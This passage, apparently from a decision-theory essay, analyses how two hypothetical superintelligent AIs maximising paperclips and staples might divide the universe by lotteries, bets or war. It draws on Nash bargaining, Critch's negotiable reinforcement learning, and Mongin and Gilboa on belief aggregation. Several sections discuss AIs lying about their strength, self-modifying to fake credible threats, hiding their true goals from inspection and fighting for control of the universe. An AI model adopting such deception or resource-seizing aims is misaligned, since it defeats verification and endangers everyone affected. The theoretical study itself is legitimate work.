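Five regions work as well as one, because one side always wins at least three of them, or 60%. But holding the five draws in sequence gives the AIs more chances to back out. After losing the first draw, an AI has to win at least three of the remaining four, which happens 31% of the time. That is just enough to keep the staple AI in the agreement, but the paperclip AI would go to war. After losing the first two, an AI's chance is 12.5%, and either AI would fight. If they use several draws, they should hand over their resources before the first one.

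Agents that value resources in proportion to their amount are in the opposite position. With 100 separate draws that each give staples a 42.5% chance, a staple AI of this kind can expect about 42.5% of the universe with little risk. It would have to lose the first 30 draws before a war for the whole universe, worth 0.30, became more attractive than continuing. Many small draws are much easier to enforce than one large draw, because a side that has lost some draws can still gain from the rest. However, agents that could benefit from this could also agree to divide the universe without any draws.

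### Lying about strength

The odds in the Nash solution depend on what war is worth to each side, so both have a reason to exaggerate that value. If the paperclip AI persuades the staple AI that it values war at 0.55 instead of 0.45, the paperclip AI's chance of winning the lottery rises from 57.5% to 62.5%. The staple AI still accepts, because its 37.5% chance is better than the 30% it expects from war.

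This calculation assumes that the lie doesn't change the staple AI's prospects in war, which would be true if the lie were about how much of the universe would survive a paperclip victory. A lie about who would win is more effective. The paperclip AI could make war seem worth 0.55 to itself by claiming a 73% chance of winning instead of 60%. The staple AI would then value war at only 0.20, and the Nash odds would rise to 67.5%.

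If both sides exaggerate, they may gain nothing. Suppose the paperclip AI claims that war is worth 0.55 to it and the staple AI claims 0.40. The Nash odds are 57.5%, the same as if both had told the truth. But if the staple AI claims 0.46 instead, no odds seem acceptable to both, and they may end up in a war that neither wanted.

Refusing to believe the other side is also risky. Powell describes a trade-off in which a better offer is more likely to prevent war but leaves less for the side that makes it. Suppose the staple AI can make one final offer. It knows that war is worth 0.45 to the paperclip AI and 0.30 to itself or, if the paperclip AI is stronger than it looks, 0.55 and 0.20. If it offers the paperclip AI a 55% chance of winning the lottery, it guarantees peace and keeps a 45% chance for itself. If it offers 45%, a weak opponent accepts and leaves it a 55% chance, but a strong one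 fights a war that is worth only 0.20 to the staple AI. The lower offer is better on average if the probability of a strong opponent is below two-sevenths (about 29%), so a sensible staple AI may knowingly accept some risk of war.

The AIs could try to solve this by agreeing on a test. The staple AI would commit to giving paperclips better odds if the paperclip AI can demonstrate the strength it claims. This works badly for secret weapons, because even revealing that such a weapon exists may help the other side prepare for it. The secret might also be a way of cheating on commitments, in which case the staple AI could not rely on the test.

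### Pretending that compromise is impossible

A side may also claim that it cannot share when it can. Powell quotes the political scientist Stacie Goddard, who argues that whether territory appears indivisible depends on how the parties justify their claims while bargaining. If so, some territory appears indivisible partly because of bargaining tactics.

Suppose each AI values its share of the universe in proportion to its size, and war is worth as much as a 45% share to the paperclip AI and a 30% share to the staple AI. If both bargain honestly, the paperclip AI gets 57.5%. But the paperclip AI falsely claims that any share below 69% is worthless to it. If the two sides can only agree on a fixed division, not a lottery, the staple AI has to choose between 31% of the universe and a war worth 30% to it. It accepts the 31%, and the lie gains the paperclip AI 11.5% of the universe.

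Lotteries remove this advantage. Given the paperclip AI's claimed values, the Nash solution gives it a 73% chance of 69% of the universe, and otherwise everything goes to staples. On average, the paperclip AI gets only 50.5%, less than it would have got by being honest. It has told the other side that the last 31% is worthless to it, so it doesn't get that part even when it wins. If it claims instead to need the entire universe, it gets a 57.5% chance of everything, which is worth exactly as much to it as the honest division.

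This protection disappears if both sides have diminishing returns. With square-root values, honest bargaining gives paperclips about 57% of the universe. If the paperclip AI claims to need 69%, the Nash solution gives it 69% for certain. The staple AI values the remaining 31% at √0.31 = 0.56 and does not want to gamble with it. A negotiator facing a claim of indivisibility should therefore offer a lottery only if their own side could tolerate one.

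### Can AIs verify each other's goals?

Ngo and Dai discussed these problems in 2025, after Ngo published his example of Alice, Bob and the cake. Ngo argued that in realistic cases, neither party would trust the other enough to give it complete control, even if the other promised to consider both sides' interests. Dai pointed him to secure joint construction.

Ngo replied that this solves the problem only if an AI's source code contains an explicit utility function, which the parties could combine with another. If the AI is a neural network that nobody can interpret, the parties can watch its construction and check every number in it without learning its goals. He thought merging depended more on having simple, readable goals than on maximising expected utility. Companies can merge fairly easily because they have something close to an explicit goal, shareholder value, and royal marriages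 could unite countries because the rulers' interests were simpler than their countries'.

He also thought that joint construction might reward lying. An agent might claim to deserve more cake because it gets very angry without it. If the other side asks for proof, the agent can agree to be rebuilt as one that really does get angry. In the running example, the paperclip AI could rebuild itself to enjoy fighting, gaining an extra 0.10 of utility from any war, win or lose. War would then be worth 0.55 to it, which an inspection would confirm, and the Nash odds would rise to 62.5%.

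Dai answered that the parties should base the merger on each AI's original goals, which they might infer from records of its training. He expected that a superintelligent AI could guess another's real goals fairly well. Ngo doubted this, because an equally intelligent opponent can put as much effort into deception as the other puts into detecting it. An AI's earlier behaviour is only limited evidence, since its goals may have sincerely changed or it may have become better at hiding them. Dai then suggested that AIs might develop a way to reveal their inner workings to any AI that offered to do the same. He compared this to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly left some of each other's spies in place so the spies could report that no attack was coming.

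Neither had evidence about real systems of this kind. Ngo's objection about neural networks still seems strong against any plan to merge two AIs' goals, but it is weaker against a lottery, because nobody has to combine two networks and the losing AI does not need to understand the winner's goals, since it gets 0 whatever they are. The AIs need to verify only the custodian, which they can write from scratch, including a short program for making the draw.

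Two superintelligent AIs that agree to a lottery still have to estimate what war is worth to each side. The custodian, the program that holds their resources, also has to defend itself and prevent the loser from taking the resources back. A short program is easy to inspect, but the more capable the AIs make the custodian, the harder it will be for them to verify.

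## What changes when the two sides disagree about the odds?

A draw that gives paperclips a 57.5% chance is worth 0.575 to the paperclip AI and 0.425 to the staple AI only because both believe those odds. A coin is a convenient way to hold a lottery because people seldom disagree about the odds of a toss. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) counts an arrangement as a lottery only if everybody assigns the same probabilities to its outcomes. But the two AIs may disagree about the odds of other events, and they can use such a disagreement to make a deal that both prefer to a fair coin.

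Suppose both AIs expect a flash of light from a distant star, and neither can influence the flash. The paperclip AI thinks there is a 70% chance that it will be red, and the staple AI thinks there is a 30% chance. They agree that the paperclip AI will get the whole universe if the flash is red, and the staple AI will get it otherwise. Each AI believes it has a 70% chance of success, so each values the deal at 0.7, compared with 0.5 for a fair coin flip.

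The deal is a bet. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the paperclip AI and the staple AI give to a red flash, the bet is worth p₁ to the first and 1 − p₂ to the second. The total is

p₁ + (1 − p₂) = 1 + (p₁ − p₂).

For a coin, p₁ and p₂ are equal and the total is 1. The bet therefore lies outside the triangle of payoffs that the AIs can reach with agreed odds, and the frontier now has a corner at (0.7, 0.7). With war still worth (0.45, 0.30), this corner is also the Nash bargaining solution. Each AI expects to do better with the bet than with the 57.5% draw.

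The disagreement doesn't have to be large. Suppose the paperclip AI gives some event a 90% chance and the staple AI gives it 80%. They can combine the event with a separate draw that both agree has a 60% chance of success, and award the universe to paperclips if both succeed and to staples otherwise. The paperclip AI thinks it has a 54% chance of winning. The staple AI puts that chance at 48%, so it thinks its own chance is 52%. Mongin (2015) points out in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that, under the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, any difference in beliefs is enough to construct a bet like this.

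### The locked safe

Disagreement can also prevent a merger. In Dai's second example, two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. They can try to open it the next day, but each attempt costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best alternative use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure of its guess at the combination, but the guesses differ because the AIs have different priors (the probabilities an agent assigns before seeing any evidence).

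If the AIs stay separate, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its guess. This is more than 2, so both try. If they merge into an agent that averages their beliefs, the new agent gives each guess a 45% chance. It expects only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 from trying either one, so it tries neither. The AIs can foresee this and refuse to merge.

The average is 45% only if each AI gives the other's guess no chance. If each instead put its remaining 10% on the other's guess, the average would be 50% and an attempt would be worth 1.5, which is still too little. The merged agent would try a guess only if it were more than two-thirds sure of it, and it cannot be that sure of two different combinations at once.

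A merged agent could satisfy both AIs if it judged each dollar by the beliefs of the AI that contributed it. It would then try both guesses, as the AIs would have done separately.

### Shifting weight towards the better predictor

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) shows that efficient agreements generally require a rule of this kind. He considers two players with different goals who build a machine to act for both of them. The machine observes and acts over time, and the players have different beliefs about what it will observe.

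In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and gives Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. An even split is worth 20 to each and a fair coin flip for the whole cake only 15. So people with diminishing returns, who would turn down a coin flip, may still want a bet. (If each were only 60% sure, the bet would be worth 18 and they should split the cake.)

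A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of the players' expected utilities after seeing the cake cannot carry out this bet. The cake's colour doesn't change how much either player likes it, so the robot has no reason to treat a red cake differently from a green one. Critch proves that every policy such a robot could follow is worse than the bet for at least one player.

An efficient policy instead chooses the action that maximises

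w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[u₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[u₂]

at every step. Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights. P₁(observations) is the probability that the first player's original beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed so far, given its actions. E₁[u₁] is the utility that the first player would now expect from the action, and the terms for the second player work in the same way. Since the value of an action can depend on what the machine does later, the machine has to work backwards from the last step, which makes the rule a recursion.

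After each observation, the machine in effect multiplies each player's weight by the probability that the player gave to that observation. In a two-cake version of the example, added here, the players start with equal weights, and each expects the second cake to have the same odds as the first, whatever tint the first had. If the first cake looks red, Alice has 0.9 of the total weight and Bob has 0.1. If the second looks green, the robot multiplies Alice's 0.9 by 0.1 and Bob's 0.1 by 0.9, which makes their weights equal again. The robot gives a whole cake to a player with more than two-thirds of the weight and otherwise splits it.

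| Tints | Alice's weight after the first cake | First cake goes to | Alice's weight after the second cake | Second cake goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, red | 90% | Alice | 99% | Alice |
| Red, green | 90% | Alice | 50% | Both |
| Green, red | 10% | Bob | 50% | Both |
| Green, green | 10% | Bob | 1% | Bob |

Alice thinks these four rows have probabilities of 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, so she expects 0.81 × 60 + 0.09 × 50 + 0.09 × 20 = 54.9. Bob also expects 54.9. Each would expect 54 from two separate bets, with the weights reset after the first cake, and 40 from splitting both cakes.

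The shift in weight settles the players' bets. In Critch's example, Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the Four Horsemen will arrive the next day, while Bob thinks the chance is only 20%. Alice should ask the machine to favour her if they appear and, in return, let it favour Bob if they don't. Both expect to gain from this exchange, so any policy that leaves it out is inefficient. An efficient policy therefore includes every bet on the machine's observations that both players would want to make.

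For paperclips and staples, the rule solves the earlier problem with fixed weights. If the flash is red, the machine makes paperclips when 0.7w is greater than 0.3(1 − w), that is, when w is above 0.3. If it is not red, the machine makes staples when w is below 0.7. The machine therefore carries out the bet for any starting weight between 0.3 and 0.7, and the AIs don't have to toss a coin or balance the weights exactly. Critch notes that the rule doesn't guarantee either side as much as it could get without a deal, so the parties still have to bargain over the weights.

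*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested the rule in FrozenLake, a small simulated world where an agent crosses a grid of ice. One party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed moves fail 20% of the time. When moves did always succeed, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. Each success multiplies the first party's relative weight by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so eight multiply it by about 6.

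In a slippery world, the agent's first move failed. The first party had assigned this zero probability, so its weight immediately fell to zero and, under this rule, could never recover. A party that is certain of something therefore loses all its influence if it turns out to be wrong.

These runs show that the rule works as designed, but no real parties had to accept the results. Desai and colleagues also calculated what the losing party would expect at each step. In the first world, the second party stayed hopeful until the agent turned away from goal 2, and then the party's expectations fell sharply. The researchers worry that such a party would be tempted to stop cooperating, like the loser of a coin toss.

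### Would two rational AIs go on disagreeing?

Critch makes the strong assumption that each player knows what the other believes and still doesn't want to change its mind. In 1976, the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two agents with the same prior must give an event the same probability if their current probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. If the two AIs still disagree about the star once their probabilities are common knowledge, they must have started with different priors.

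Before betting, the paperclip AI should therefore ask why the staple AI is willing to bet. If the staple AI has observed the star for longer, its confidence is evidence that the flash will not be red. Critch suggests that one player might accept a lower weight in exchange for the other's information, but he leaves the terms of that trade as an open problem.

An example from Mongin shows how much private information can matter. Two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it in secret and put it back. Suppose a tenth of the balls are white and the rest are black, and both people draw white. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so each sees only a 10% chance that they drew an even number of white balls in total. An agent that averaged their beliefs would also say 10%. But anyone who knows how they reached their answers can infer that both drew white, so the total is certainly even.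 The two people will realise this too if they tell each other their answers.

### Agreement for contradictory reasons

In the bet on the star, each AI thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, but their true chances cannot add up to more than 100%. Mongin calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, because the parties prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. He imagines a poor country where everybody wants a bridge to a rich neighbour. One group wants it because they expect it to end the country's traditional way of life. The other group wants to keep that way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. He argues that an international organisation should not treat this unanimity as a reason to fund the bridge.

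Gilboa and colleagues give a harsher example. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel to the death, though either can back down. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing at −5, so he wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five-sixths, or about 83%. Each thinks his own chance is at least 85%. If they had similar beliefs, they would not fight.

These cases matter for mergers because two requirements on an agent that represents a group can conflict. The agent must have a single set of probabilities and a single utility function, like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, and it must follow every preference that all the members share. Mongin describes a theorem showing that when the members' beliefs and goals both differ, the agent can generally meet both requirements only by copying one member's beliefs or goals, and that it cannot meet both at all under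 a stronger version of the second requirement.

Critch still requires the agent to follow shared preferences, but gives up the single set of probabilities. Gilboa and colleagues keep the single set and require the agent to follow shared preferences only over lotteries, where everybody agrees on the odds. They prove that the agent's beliefs must then be a weighted average of the members' beliefs, and its utility function a weighted sum of theirs. An agent that gives the two AIs equal weight would put the chance of a red flash at 50%, so it would see no advantage in the bet over a coin toss. In the safe example, an agent with averaged beliefs would keep the dollars, so the AIs refuse to build one.

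Pivato and Tchouante (2024) object in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* that even this restricted rule can require a group to do something all its members would reject if they pooled their private information.

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes another test, which separates bets from other deals without averaging anybody's beliefs. A change counts as an improvement only if everybody prefers it and would still prefer it under some shared belief. The bet on the star passes when the alternative is war. If both AIs gave a red flash a 60% chance, the bet would be worth 0.60 and 0.40, which is better than war for both. The bet fails when the alternative is a fair coin, because no shared probability can give both AIs more than 50%. This seems the right judgment for an outsider to make, because war sometimes leaves both AIs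 with nothing, so avoiding it is a gain, whereas exactly one AI succeeds under either the bet or the coin.

The two guesses at the safe also fail the test. Both attempts would be worthwhile only if each guess had more than a two-thirds chance of being right. If only the AI that opens the safe gets the contents, the AIs together give up 4 for something worth 3.

None of this gives the parties a reason to refuse a bet. Each AI accepts the deal beforehand because, given its own beliefs, it expects to gain, and it has no other beliefs to use. Mongin's argument is about what a social observer should conclude, and Gilboa and colleagues say that they are not arguing against the duel taking place. If a mediator ruled out bets, the AIs could make them without the mediator.

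The objection also depends on separating beliefs from tastes, since only beliefs can be wrong. We can't always tell the two apart from an agent's choices. Someone who thinks heads has a 90% chance makes the same bets as someone who thinks it has a 50% chance but cares nine times as much about what happens if it lands heads. Mongin sets this complication aside. It doesn't affect the paperclips and staples example, where success is worth 1 to each AI whatever colour the star flashes, so the AIs must be disagreeing about the facts.

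### When both sides expect to win the war

If the AIs disagree about who would win a war, there may be no lottery that both prefer to fighting. Suppose each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, and both think the winner would have a 75% chance of reaching its target. By its own estimate, each then has a 0.75 × 0.7 = 52.5% chance of reaching its target through war, and no draw with agreed odds can give both more than 50%. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary of the economist, illustrates spurious unanimity with two sides that both choose war because each is confident of winning.

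No lottery is acceptable to both AIs if their estimates of their own chances of winning a war add up to more than 1/s, where s is the chance that enough survives for the winner to reach its target. With s at 0.75, the estimates have to total more than 133%. If the paperclip AI correctly puts its chance at 60%, the staple AI would have to put its own above 73%, when it is really 40%. The less damage war does, the smaller the error needed to rule out a lottery. With s at 0.95, an estimate above about 45% from the staple AI would be enough.

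Fearon argues that rational states should know that there is only one true probability of victory. Some settlement must then be better for both than war, even if optimism on both sides makes it hard to find. He also argues that ignorance alone cannot explain war, because states could share what they know. One reason they don't is that each side can gain by exaggerating its strength. But two AIs with different priors may still disagree after a full and honest exchange.

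Two sides that are too overconfident to agree to a lottery could still bet on who would win a war. Suppose they can run a simulated war that both accept as a reliable guide to the outcome of a real one, and they agree to give the universe to the winner. Because each side expects to win the simulation 70% of the time and the simulation destroys nothing, the bet is worth 0.7 to each, compared with 0.525 for a real war.

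The loser of a simulation would also have less reason to fight than the loser of a coin toss. Losing a simulation it trusts should persuade it that it would probably lose a war, whereas after a coin toss, which is no evidence of strength, it would still think it had a 70% chance of winning. With an all-or-nothing goal, however, even a small chance of victory is a reason to fight, so both AIs should hand over their resources before the simulation starts.
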